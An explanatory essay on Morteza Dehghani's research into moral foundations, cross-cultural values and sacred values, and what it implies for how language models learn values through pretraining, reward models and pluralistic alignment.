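# What Morteza Dehghani's moral psychology research implies for AI value alignment

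## Dehghani's research and how AI systems learn human values

Morteza Dehghani is an Iranian-American psychologist and computer scientist at the University of Southern California (USC). He studies which moral values people hold, how those values differ between cultures, how they show up in language, and what happens when someone tries to bargain over them. AI value alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that act in line with human values. Moral psychology is relevant to alignment because chatbots learn human values mostly from text that people wrote and from people's judgments of the chatbots' answers, and moral psychologists have long experience with both kinds of material. Dehghani has written little about how to align AI, so most of the lessons for alignment are inferences from his results.

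### From moral decisions to language models

Dehghani earned his doctorate in computer science at Northwestern University in 2009 under Ken Forbus, an AI researcher, and Douglas Medin, a cognitive psychologist. His early work draws on both fields. His USC Dornsife faculty profile lists a 2008 computer model of moral decision-making called MoralDM, a 2009 thesis on the same subject, and two papers on Iran's nuclear program as a sacred value, meaning one that its holder refuses to give up for any benefit.

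He moved to USC in 2011, and his research gradually turned to language. With colleagues, he measured moral rhetoric in text, studied how concern for purity relates to who connects with whom in social networks, and published a collection of 35,000 tweets that annotators had labeled for moral sentiment. His page at USC Dornsife's Center for Computational Language Sciences, which he directs, focuses on his interest in how extreme moral worldviews lead to prejudice, violence and hate. He also runs the Cognition, Alignment and Language in Machines Lab. The word "alignment" seems to be a recent addition, since Grimmett still called the group the Morality and Language Lab in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, USC's account of a paper Dehghani published in March 2026.

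Most of what Dehghani has said about alignment is in that paper. In a preprint of it, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are making people write and reason more alike. They said developers should follow the principle of pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI to serve people whose values differ. In the journal version, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) drop the term but keep the idea, asking developers to make "meaningful human diversity" a central criterion when they build and evaluate models. They report mixed results for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers that people prefer. Reinforcement learning has improved models' reasoning, but other researchers found that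 it also made the models' writing less varied. They leave open whether such methods could ever reproduce the full range of human thinking, or whether that would take different data, objectives and architectures. They also grant that diversity has drawbacks, since people coordinate more easily when they share standards.

Dehghani identifies a problem and calls for change, but he does not settle whose judgments developers should collect or what they should do when those judgments conflict. He appears not to have published an alignment proposal that answers either question. The closest technical work in his circle is *Reasoning on a Spectrum* (2025), whose lead author is his co-author Alireza Ziabari. It aligns language models with styles of thinking, either fast and intuitive or slow and step-by-step, rather than with values.

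### Moral foundations theory

Much of Dehghani's research on values starts from moral foundations theory, which says that moral judgment rests on several distinct concerns. The theory lists five:

- Care: people get angry at someone who kicks a dog.
- Fairness: they resent a colleague who takes the credit for shared work.
- Loyalty: they think badly of a man who mocks his own family in front of strangers.
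- Authority: they disapprove of a pupil who swears at a teacher.
- Purity, also called sanctity: a religious family may refuse to cook in a pan that once held pork, although the pan is clean and nobody would fall ill.

Care and fairness are the individualizing concerns, because they protect individual people. Loyalty, authority and purity are the binding concerns, because they hold a group together. (The MFQ-2, a revised 2023 questionnaire that Dehghani co-wrote, splits fairness into equality and proportionality.) Political arguments often draw on different concerns. Sourati and colleagues give the example of US Senate speeches about abortion, in which Democrats emphasize fairness and rights while Republicans talk more about purity and sexual morality. If that is right, the two parties differ in more than how much weight they give a shared consideration.

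Some psychologists don't accept that the concerns are separate. Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray defend the theory of dyadic morality, which holds that moral judgments are based largely on perceived harm. On that account, the family with the pan does see a victim of some kind, perhaps the soul of whoever eats from it. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026), which has Dehghani as last author, describes the evidence from human subjects as graded. Studies often find several dimensions, but these correlate with each other. In brain scans, activity for the different concerns overlaps, but researchers can still tell the concerns apart.

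The dispute affects what an AI system needs to learn. If people's moral judgments were only about harm, a system that had learned what people count as harm would have learned most of what it needed. If moral pluralism is true, meaning that people hold several concerns that do not reduce to one, the same system would have gaps, mostly where binding concerns are at stake. Pluralism in this sense describes what people care about. It does not imply that they are right to care about it, or that an AI system should defer to every concern it finds.

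### How a language model acquires values

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text, training it to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. Nobody labels anything as right or wrong at this stage, but the text is full of praise, blame, excuses and sermons, and a model has to learn some of their patterns to predict it well.

Yu and colleagues looked for that pattern inside 14 open models, seven that had only been pretrained and the same seven after further training to follow instructions. For each foundation, the researchers ran about 200 short scenarios through a model, averaged its internal activations, and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios. This gave them one direction per foundation. They then ran Reddit posts through the model and checked whether posts that people had labeled with a foundation lay further along its direction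 than a baseline of ordinary social conventions. They did for all five foundations in all seven pretrained models. Further training had mixed effects. It made care more distinct in one Llama model and all five foundations less distinct in one Qwen model. When the researchers shifted a model's activations along one of the directions, its answers to the matching MFQ-2 questions moved steadily with the shift in 68 of 70 cases.

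The paper presents this as support for pluralism over harm-based accounts, which seems too strong. The researchers chose the five categories in advance and looked for a direction for each, and directions that a computer can tell apart may still share a large common component, which could be harm. Some of the separations were also small. The paper's summary of the 35 results reports only that each exceeded an AUC of 0.55, which means a moral post outranks a conventional one 55 times in 100, compared with 50 for guessing. The experiment does establish the more modest but still useful point that pretraining alone leaves workable moral distinctions in a model, before any human has judged one of its answers.

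A pretrained model continues text but is not yet very good at answering questions, so developers usually fine-tune it on a smaller set of example answers. They then collect human comparisons by showing annotators a prompt with two answers, A and B, and asking which is better.

From these choices developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a single number. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) sets out the standard assumptions. Each annotator attaches some hidden value to each answer, a bit of random noise disturbs those values at the moment of choice, and the annotator picks whichever answer comes out higher. If the noise follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, the probability of each choice has a simple form, the Bradley-Terry formula:

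P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of the two answers. Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. The gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that A will win about 73 comparisons out of 100. Equal rewards give 50 out of 100, and a gap of 3 gives about 95. The prediction depends only on the gap, so rewards of 102 and 101 also give about 73.

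Fitting reverses the calculation by inferring rewards from choices. If answer A won 73 of 100 comparisons with answer B, the reward gap that best explains the result is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is almost exactly 1. This result could arise in very different ways. All 100 annotators may have found the answers close, each with a 73% chance of picking A. Or 73 of them may always pick A and the other 27 always pick B, because the two groups care about different things. The standard pipeline averages the annotators' probabilities before it fits the rewards, and the average is 0.73 in both cases, so it produces the same reward model for a crowd of mildly undecided people as for a community with a firm minority.

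According to *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025), researchers working on preference tuning generally assume that people want the same things, so they merge people's choices by majority vote or by combining rankings before fitting a model. A majority vote records a 73-to-27 split in favor of A only as a win for A.

Last, developers optimize the language model against the reward model. The language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually penalize the language model for drifting too far from its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only for answers that resemble the ones annotators saw. No human needs to read anything during this step. If the reward model is wrong about what people want, training will push the language model toward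 the same error.

Laboratories have since added written principles and AI feedback to this method. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, both of which describe in ordinary prose how a model should behave. A developer can have a language model use such a document to critique and rewrite a draft answer, or to choose between two answers in place of a human annotator. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) treats both language models and reward models as "algorithmic annotators" and compares them with human ones. It acknowledges that their preferences may be less rich and less accurate than people's, but argues that in practice those preferences control what a model writes.

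Written principles let a developer state a rule directly instead of hoping that thousands of human comparisons add up to it. But somebody still has to choose the rules, and an AI judge's understanding of words like "respect" or "harm" comes from the same body of text and, often, the same sort of human comparisons.

### Three convenient assumptions

This way of training is easiest to defend if three things are true:

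1. Text captures people's values.
2. Values trade off on one scale.
3. Disagreement between annotators is noise.

All three are simplifications that keep the data collection and the mathematics manageable. Very few developers would accept them all without qualification, and some have built methods to avoid one or another.

Pretraining depends most directly on the idea that text captures values. By hiring annotators, developers already concede that raw text is not enough. But annotators judge text too. They choose between two written answers, so the data don't show what they would do, or give up, when the matter affected their own lives. It also matters whose text is used. Sourati and colleagues argue that training data overrepresent dominant languages and ideologies, so that models reflect a narrow slice of human experience.

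The reward model introduces the single scale by reducing everything that matters about an answer to one number, so a large enough gain on one concern can make up for a loss on any other. A developer can imitate an absolute prohibition by attaching an enormous penalty to violating it, and that may be enough for many purposes. But a large enough gain could still outweigh the penalty, whereas a person who holds a value sacred denies that any gain could justify violating it.

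Treating disagreement as noise is sometimes sensible. If one of three annotators checking a summary misses a factual error, the disagreement comes from a mistake. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) assumes that each pair has a correct label and that annotators differ in their ability to find it. An annotator with no ability labels at random, and in one worked case annotators label about 67.5% of pairs "correctly". *Omni-Reward* (2025), which introduced a test set for reward models, had three doctoral students in computer science label every item and discarded 15% of items because the labels conflicted. The students were judging against written criteria, so a conflict may well have come from a slip or a vague criterion. Applying the same rule to moral questions would remove the items on which people's values differ.

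There is some direct evidence that this reduces accuracy. *Beyond the Binary* (2024) tested what was then the most downloaded reward model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and found that its scores matched human preferences significantly worse on subjective questions, where more than one answer could be right.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes one alternative, low-rank reward modeling, which fits a small set of basic reward functions to all annotators' choices and then gives each annotator personal weights on them. Two people who disagree about A and B can then each have a reward model that fits their own choices, so the method doesn't have to treat their disagreement as noise or either person as mistaken. But each person's model still gives every answer a single number, so the method still assumes that answers can be ranked on a single scale.

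## Moral values across cultures and how much of them text captures

A language model can learn only the values that affect what people write. To see how much it misses, we can compare the values people report when researchers ask them directly with those that appear in their writing and in the models trained on it.

### Six concerns in 25 populations

Most moral psychology has studied WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) populations, and the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire worked poorly outside them. In Iran, people's answers did not group into the five concerns, so comparing raw scores between Iranians and Americans meant little. Atari, Haidt, Dehghani and colleagues set out to build a better questionnaire in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023). They wrote 116 statements, tested them in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, and gave the best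 50 to 3,902 people in 19 more nations, about 205 in each. Participants rated how well each statement described them, from 1 to 5. The final version, the MFQ-2, has 36 statements, six for each of six concerns.

There are now six concerns because critics argued that "fairness" mixed up two ideas, equality and proportionality. Some of the new statements favor equal incomes for everyone, while others favor more money for people who work harder. Many people want both, and across the 19 nations the correlation between the two was weakly positive, so they are not opposite ends of one scale. The correlation averaged 0.21 and ranged from about zero in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates.

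This complicates asking annotators which of two answers is fairer. Suppose a chatbot has to advise on how to divide a bonus within a team in which one member did most of the work. Some people would call an equal split fair, and others would call a split by effort fair. The label "fair" doesn't show which meaning the annotator had in mind.

Nations also differed in how strongly people endorsed each concern. Cultural distance from the United States went with higher scores on all six (though the result for equality was not statistically reliable), and most strongly with higher scores on purity. These are the averages for five of the nations that Atari and colleagues surveyed:

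| Nation | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.38 | 3.56 | 4.37 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 4.19 |
| Nigeria | 4.32 | 2.90 | 4.14 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 3.80 |
| France | 4.08 | 3.23 | 4.12 | 3.86 | 3.88 | 3.09 |
| Ireland | 4.01 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 3.29 | 3.49 | 2.51 |
| Japan | 3.03 | 2.27 | 3.14 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.63 |

Ireland and Nigeria score almost the same on equality but differ by well over a point on purity. An assistant that reflected average Irish views might be acceptable in Nigeria when discussing incomes but cause offense when discussing sex.

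Some of these gaps may come from the way people use rating scales. Among all 19 nations, Egypt has the highest average on five concerns and Japan the lowest on five. Egyptians may moralize more about everything, or they may just be readier to pick the top of the scale. Atari and colleagues checked whether individual statements worked the same way in every country, and every concern passed the conventional threshold except purity, the one most strongly linked to cultural distance. Much of the problem with purity came from Argentina, Chile and a statement comparing the body to a temple, so the gap between Ireland and Egypt is probably real. But the check cannot detect a general habit of agreeing, because agreement with any of the 36 statements counts as concern, so the habit would raise all the scores together.

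The samples are also limited. Participants in Kenya and Nigeria answered in English, and PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* quotes the researchers' caveat that all participants were educated enough to fill in an online survey.

The relationships among the concerns also vary by country. In American data from the older questionnaire, care and fairness form one cluster (individualizing concerns), and loyalty, authority and purity form another (binding concerns). Atari and colleagues found a single cluster of all six concerns in 16 of the 19 nations. Ireland, New Zealand and Peru had two clusters, and in Peru equality was grouped with purity. Authority had the strongest ties to the other concerns in 14 nations, but equality had the strongest ties in Belgium and proportionality in Morocco.

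Religion was strongly linked to some moral concerns and weakly linked to others. Religious affiliation accounted for about 46% of the variation in purity scores but only 8% of the variation in care scores. Muslims averaged 3.94 on purity, Christians 3.21 and people without a religion 2.45, though most of the Muslims lived in four Arab countries, so the comparison partly reflects nationality. A system trained on American data to predict the rest of a user's values from a few answers would therefore do badly in much of the world.

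*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, a study of 90 societies, gives a simpler picture. Across these societies, people largely agreed about which concerns a given behavior raises, such as whether it is vulgar or inconsiderate, but differed in how much weight they gave those concerns. If that held for morality generally, a developer could teach a model one set of concepts and adjust how much each one counts for each society. But the two studies measured different things. People in Peru and Ireland may well agree that swearing in a library is vulgar, while their concerns for purity and equality go together in Peru but not in Ireland.

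### What people's posts give away

Dehghani's group has tested how much people's ordinary writing reveals about their values. In *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language*, Kennedy and colleagues (2021) collected 107,798 Facebook updates, about 40 per person, from 2,691 English speakers who had also filled in the original questionnaire. They tried to predict each person's scores from the posts using several language-processing methods.

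They measured accuracy with R², the share of the differences between people that the predictions account for. A value of 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone, and 1 is perfect. The results ranged from 0.04 for concern about fairness to 0.21 for concern about purity. The typical error is √(1 − R²) times the error from guessing the average, so using someone's posts reduces it by about 11% for purity and 2% for fairness.

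Fairness may have been hard to predict from text partly because the questionnaire measured it less reliably. In one of Atari and colleagues' samples, the old fairness questions had a reliability of 0.64, against 0.86 for purity. But the standard correction, dividing each R² by the reliability, only raises the figures to about 0.06 for fairness and 0.24 for purity. Another reason may be that the old questions combined equality and proportionality. Somebody who posts about billionaires and somebody who posts about lazy colleagues could get the same fairness score, so a program looking for the language of "fairness" would have no single pattern to find. Repeating the study with the MFQ-2 would show whether this is right.

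People also moralize less than they think. PsyPost's *Everyday talk contains less moral content than assumed, study finds* describes another study with Dehghani as last author, in which participants estimated that 21.5% of everyday talk had moral content. The researchers found 3.9% in audio recordings, and 2.2% of Facebook posts contained moral language. Fairness made up 47.5% of the moral language on Facebook and care 31.4%. Loyalty, authority and purity together appeared in about one post in 200, if each post counted toward only one concern.

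The amount of text about a value is a poor guide to how many people hold it or how strongly. Fairness is the most common moral topic on Facebook, but it is also the concern that is hardest to infer from a person's posts. Almost everyone complains about unfairness, so a complaint does little to distinguish one person from another, whereas talk about purity is rare and more revealing. Some values may show up mainly in what people don't write. *The Relationship between Moral Concerns and Language* (Kennedy, Atari and colleagues, 2020) found that people with a strong concern for authority used fewer words for vices.

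These findings don't limit what a language model can learn about morality in general. Its training text includes scripture, court rulings and novels as well as status updates, and it only needs to learn that many people care about purity, not which people do. The low accuracy matters when a developer wants to infer the values of a particular user, or of a population that wrote little of the training text.

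### Models' estimates of national values

*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately models estimate the values of whole populations. Atari and Jesse Graham, two of the MFQ-2's creators, were involved, but Dehghani was not. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer questions about the six concerns, and compared the estimates with answers from 90,802 people.

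*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States and Australia and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They overestimated care and authority in the West, and underestimated equality and purity almost everywhere. The largest errors were for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The researchers then surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language and prompted the models in local languages such as Arabic and Urdu, but the estimates for non-Western populations were still too low. The pattern also appeared with a different questionnaire, based on a theory that treats morality as a set of strategies for cooperation.

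The most likely explanation is that the models were trained on too little text from these places and filled the gap with Western patterns. Rating habits could also explain some of the errors. If people in Nigeria tend to choose high numbers for everything, a model that captured their values perfectly but not this habit would seem to underestimate their moral concern. But such a habit wouldn't explain why the errors were especially large for purity.

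GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models do better overall. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) found that correlations with human judgments were often near zero or negative for older and smaller models, but substantially higher for advanced instruction-tuned ones. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) compared 20 models with the World Values Survey in 55 countries and a Pew survey in 39, and found that the top models followed people's answers closely. In both studies, models still fit Western countries better than others. A high correlation can also hide the error that Zewail and colleagues found, because if a model placed every country's concern for purity exactly half a point too low, its estimates would still correlate perfectly with the survey.

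Even an accurate national average hides disagreement within the country. Yu and colleagues cite *Perils and Opportunities in Using Large Language Models in Psychological Research*, published in 2024 by Suhaib Abdurahman, Dehghani and others, as evidence that models' answers varied too little and that the links between different traits were weaker than they should have been. A researcher who used such a model in place of a thousand participants would see much less disagreement than real participants would show.

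That result is about models that are now several generations old, and more recent evidence is mixed. *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) found that models' judgments of anti-civic behavior barely varied between countries and that their judgments on personal and bioethical matters clustered around WEIRD values, but that their attitudes to political violence became more dispersed. More variation is not always an improvement, because it can have causes unrelated to moral disagreement. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that merely relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgments.

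### Moral concerns inside the models

Since a model's answers can depend on such trivia, the directions that Yu and colleagues found inside models are a useful second source. Activations are long lists of numbers, and each direction is a difference between two averages. For purity, with the activations taken at the last token of each scenario, it is:

v = mean(purity scenarios) − mean(convention scenarios)

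In the convention scenarios, somebody breaks an ordinary social convention. The researchers then scaled v, the difference between the average activations for purity and for conventions, to length 1. A post's purity score is the dot product of v with the post's activations. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each list of activations has 4,096 numbers, but suppose it had only two, and the averages were (3, 1) for purity and (1, 1) for conventions. The difference is (2, 0), which scales to (1, 0), so a post with activations (2.5, 4) scores 2.5.

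Across the 35 combinations of a concern and a purely pretrained model, the distance between posts about the concern and posts about conventions ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 times the typical spread within a group. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the curves overlap by about 94% at a distance of 0.16 and about 72% at 0.71. These distances are also on the high side, because the researchers used the model's best layer for each concern, counting only layers where the difference was in the expected direction.

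Later training also made purity more distinct in a Mistral model, but it barely changed the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The effect of alignment training on how a model represents morality evidently varies between models.

The paper concludes that these results support moral pluralism. Pluralism says that the concerns are separate from each other, so it is not enough to separate each one from social conventions. Yu and colleagues compare the concerns with each other in an appendix, where the separation is less clear. Purity is separate from the rest in 12 of the 14 models, but loyalty and authority nearly merge in all 14, at distances between 0.06 and 0.27. Fairness is closer to authority than to care in 12 models, although the theory pairs it with care. The models' morality seems to have about three parts: care, purity, and a group made up of fairness, loyalty and authority. The researchers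 suspect that training rewards compliance and so pulls that last group together. They also warn in the appendix that the results are not a direct test of the theory, and this caution fits the evidence better than their conclusion does.

These measurements are all compatible with a harm-based theory like Schein and Gray's. Different harms are described in different words, so a model would learn to tell them apart, just as it can tell burns from fractures even though both are injuries. To test between the two theories, researchers could have people rate how much harm they see in each scenario, remove the part of the activations that tracks those ratings, and check whether the five concerns can still be distinguished. If they can, and they still predict what people condemn, harm alone could not fully explain those judgments. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how their directions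 relate to harm-based theory.

It matters little to a developer whether a model treats a family's refusal to use a pan that once held pork as a matter of purity or of harm, broadly defined. But a definition of harm limited to injury and distress would be too narrow to explain the refusal.

A model can represent a moral concern that has little effect on its answers. In the small instruction-tuned Llama model, pushing the activations toward authority shifted answers to authority questions less than a fifth as much as a comparable push toward care shifted answers to care questions. Pushing on ten narrower features linked to authority had a clearer effect. The researchers conclude that later training had partly obscured the authority signal without erasing it.

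Their behavioral evidence comes only from questionnaires. The main test covered only the questions that matched each push, so a push that raised agreement with every moral statement would have passed. Another test is somewhat reassuring, because pushing from authority toward care moved answers on a separate values questionnaire in the predicted direction in 76% of cases, though it moved political self-descriptions as predicted in only 4 of 14 models. Even so, a chatbot could register the pan as a matter of purity, agree on a questionnaire that purity matters, and still tell the family to wash the pan and get on with dinner.

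### When AI rewrites the text

Language models are also changing the text that people use to study values. Sourati, Dehghani and others analyzed more than 880,000 texts in a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, separate from their essay on homogenization. They linked the use of AI writing tools to a 21% to 50% fall in the variance of writing complexity. Because variance is a squared quantity, the typical distance of a text from the average shrank by about 11% to 29%.

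Rewriting of this kind should make it harder to infer moral values from text. Kennedy and colleagues could predict people's concerns only because people with different values wrote differently, and they found that each concern had its own pattern of emotional, social and relational language. A chatbot that polishes an angry post and a pious one into the same pleasant prose removes some of those cues, even if it keeps the content of both. Complexity is only one feature of writing, and the loss also depends on the concern. Predictions about fairness were not very accurate to begin with, so they had less accuracy to lose than predictions about purity. Polished posts can also end up in the training data of later models, which would then learn how people write partly from text that earlier chatbots rewrote. Anyone who wants to know what the writers value will need their unpolished drafts or will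 have to ask them.

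## Sacred values and rewards that put everything on one scale

A developer who knows that someone cares about purity or national independence still doesn't know what that person would accept in exchange for it. Some people say they wouldn't trade it for anything. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, say that a protected value (their name for a sacred value) has an infinite rate of substitution, meaning that no amount of another good makes up for losing some of it. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, found that people respond with moral outrage when somebody puts a price on a sacred value.

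### A price for Iran's nuclear program

In Dehghani's first study of this kind, *Emerging sacred values*, Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009) asked only 75 Iranians, nearly all of them university graduates, how they felt about Iran giving up its nuclear program. Participants could answer that it definitely needed to happen, that they did not object, that it was acceptable only if the benefits were great enough, or that it shouldn't happen no matter how great the benefits. The researchers took the last answer as a sign of a sacred value.

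Half the participants then read about a deal in which Iran gives up the program and the United States drastically cuts its military aid to Israel. The other half read about the same deal plus $40 billion from the European Union. Because the subject was politically sensitive, participants predicted how other Iranians would react instead of giving their own opinions. Those with a sacred value predicted more anger and less approval when the deal included the money. Everyone else gave about the same answers either way. But only eight people held a sacred value, and the drop in approval narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). The researchers argued that the result was still credible because an earlier study of Israelis and Palestinians had found the same pattern.

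Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran’s nuclear program*, repeated the test on a much larger scale and in Farsi. They asked about nuclear energy and nuclear weapons separately, which the first survey had not done, and they added a threat. In the energy experiment, 1,418 people answered the same four-option question and then read one of three deals, chosen at random:

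- Plain: Iran gives up its nuclear energy program and surrenders its facilities to the United Nations, and Israel does the same.
- Reward: the plain deal, plus $40 billion for Iran.
- Threat: the plain deal, with additional sanctions if Iran refuses.

Fourteen percent of participants (193 people) held a sacred value. The reward and the threat had similar effects, so the researchers combined them. Among people with a sacred value, adding either one lowered approval of the deal (p = 0.041) and raised the anger they expected from other Iranians (p = 0.013). This backfire effect did not appear among people without a sacred value, and suspicion that the deal was a trick did not explain it.

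The evidence is weaker for approval than for anger. For approval, the researchers used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the direction they predicted. An ordinary two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about 0.08. The researchers did have earlier studies to base their prediction on.

In the weapons experiment, 75 of 579 people (13%) held a sacred value, but the backfire effect did not appear. The researchers concluded that the effect was specific to energy. Their plausible explanation was that Iran's leaders had defended nuclear energy as an inalienable right, while many of its religious leaders had declared the use of nuclear weapons forbidden. But an effect can be significant in one experiment and not in another even if it does not reliably differ between them. When the researchers compared the experiments directly, they found no significant difference in the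 effect on anger (p = 0.067) or approval (p = 0.55).

The weapons experiment was also too small to be conclusive. The energy experiment, with 193 people, had test statistics of 1.75 for approval and 2.50 for anger. If the backfire effect had been as large for weapons, the 75 people in that experiment would have produced about 1.1 and 1.6, neither of which is significant. So the studies give fair evidence that bargaining angers a minority of Iranians when the subject is nuclear energy, but they leave open whether weapons are different.

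The size of that minority is uncertain too. The researchers recruited participants online and offered them only hypothetical deals. In the energy experiment, 83% of participants were men and 44% lived outside Iran. Sacred values were more common among participants in Iran (15.4%, against 10.0% abroad) and more common still in its rural provinces (18.1%), so the share of people with sacred values might well have been higher than 14% in a representative sample.

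### MoralDM and the famine convoy

Before running these surveys, Dehghani had tried to build sacred values into a computer program. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai et al., 2008) describes MoralDM, a program meant to make the choices that ordinary people make, whether or not those choices are right. The paper's main example is a scenario from an earlier psychology experiment. A convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Sending it to a second camp instead would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Participants tended not to redirect the convoy.

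MoralDM is supposed to reach the same decision as follows:

1. A language module turns a simplified English version of the story into logical statements, with some help from a human operator.
2. The program adds up the consequences. Diverting the convoy saves 1,000 and kills 100, for a utility of 900. Doing nothing has a utility of −900.
3. It checks whether the case involves anything on its list of sacred values. Human life is on the list.
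4. It compares the two utilities on a scale whose coarseness depends on a parameter, k, between 0 and 1. A sacred value raises k, which makes the program less sensitive to quantity, so that two utilities it would otherwise treat as far apart count as close.
5. It decides. With no sacred value at stake, it takes the option with the higher utility. With a sacred value and close utilities, it takes the option that doesn't violate the value, which here means doing nothing. With a sacred value and utilities that differ by an order of magnitude, it goes back to the higher utility.

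The program also adjusts k for how the harm comes about. People are more willing to throw a bomb onto a patio where it will kill one guest than to throw one guest onto the bomb. The adjustment doesn't change the convoy case, since neither option uses a person in that way. A separate module looks for similar cases that the program has already solved and suggests the same decision.

Sacred values make MoralDM less sensitive to the number of lives at stake, but they are not absolute. Under the last rule in step 5, a large enough difference in the numbers is supposed to override them.

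The mechanism is easy to follow, but the printed formulas don't produce it. For utilities a and b, they are:

k = 1 − |a/b|

ɛ = k/(1 − k) if k is below ½, and (1 − k)/k otherwise

a and b are close if |a − b| ≤ k × (the larger of |a| and |b|), and distant if not

When a sacred value is involved, the program replaces k with k + ɛ. For utilities of 900 and −900, k is 0. The paper gives ɛ as 1, which raises k to 1, and classes the utilities as close. But the formula for ɛ gives 0/1, which is 0, so k should stay at 0. Even a k of 1 wouldn't make the utilities close, because they differ by 1,800 and the limit would be 900. Under its own formulas, the program should class the utilities as distant, go back to choosing the higher utility and divert the convoy.

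This is more than a misprint in one paper. *Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making*, by Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, gives the same figures, as does Dehghani's 2009 dissertation, *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making*. *MoralDM*, also by Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, uses a road-safety example with utilities of 150 and −150 and leaves out the formula for k. Any such pair has the same problem, because dividing a number by its own negative always gives a k of 0.

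The program rules printed in an appendix to the dissertation may explain what happened. They appear to set k from the sizes of the two groups of people, 100 and 1,000, and not from the net utilities. If we ignore the minus sign on the deaths, k is 1 − 100/1,000, or 0.9, and ɛ is about 0.11. The gap between the groups is 900. With a sacred value, the limit is about 1,011, so the numbers count as close and the program leaves the convoy alone. Without one, the limit is about 789, so the numbers count as distant and the program diverts the convoy. Both results match the papers' descriptions of how MoralDM behaves.

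This reading breaks the last rule. If k is calculated from the same two numbers the program is comparing, the gap between them always equals k times the larger one, so raising k even slightly makes the numbers count as close. One death would count as close to a million deaths, and the program would never go back to choosing the option with higher utility. Either the working code differed from the printed rules, or the exception for very large differences never applied.

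MoralDM still matched the majority of participants in all 8 scenarios of one experiment and in 11 of 12 in another. In the second experiment, its rules alone matched the majority in 8 scenarios, and comparison with solved cases added three more. The rules failed on a scenario about Israeli settlements, for example, because the program had no information that the land was sacred to Israelis.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that always rejected the option with the higher utility would have scored perfectly. Most participants rejected that option in every scenario, so the tests also could not show whether MoralDM chooses it when it should.

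Dehghani presented four of the scenarios, including the convoy, to 270 people in Iran. Two-thirds held human life sacred, but 79% of those people would have diverted the convoy. Many said that sacrificing a smaller group to save a larger one was justified. But among participants who held an old-growth forest sacred, 89% refused to trade it for a similar but larger one. After Dehghani added a rule that permits sacrifice, the program matched the majority in all four scenarios, though he had written the rule to fit those answers.

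An AI system therefore can't predict a user's decisions from a list of the user's sacred values alone. Two people who both hold life sacred can give the convoy opposite orders. Decisions also depend on what the sacred value is being traded for. The convoy case trades lives for lives, while the Iranian deals offered money for something that a minority thought money shouldn't buy.

### What a single number can represent

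All of this work predates the reward models used to train chatbots, so its relevance to them is inferred. The backfire effect by itself is no problem for a reward model, which scores a whole answer at once and can therefore score the deal with $40 billion lower than the deal without the money. The effect only rules out the simpler assumption that every attractive feature adds to the score.

Strict priority is harder to represent. Suppose a system compares outcomes by how much forest survives and how much money people make, and that both can vary continuously. Someone who gives the forest strict priority always prefers more forest, and lets money decide only between outcomes with exactly the same amount of it. No reward function can match these preferences, for a reason that economists have long known:

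1. For any given amount of forest, an outcome with more money must get a higher reward than one with less. So each amount of forest takes up a stretch of the reward scale, not just a point.
2. The stretches for different amounts of forest cannot overlap, because an outcome with more forest beats every outcome with less.
3. Every stretch contains at least one fraction, so each amount of forest would need a fraction of its own.
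4. There are more possible amounts of forest than there are fractions, so the scale has no room for them all.

A chatbot doesn't face this problem in practice. It has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum answer length, so it can give only finitely many answers, which can be ranked and numbered. A penalty is often enough. If benefits range from 0 to 100 and violations come in whole numbers, a reward of benefit − 101 × violations gives avoiding violations strict priority over benefit, because even the best answer with one violation scores −1, which is below the 0 scored by the worst answer with none.

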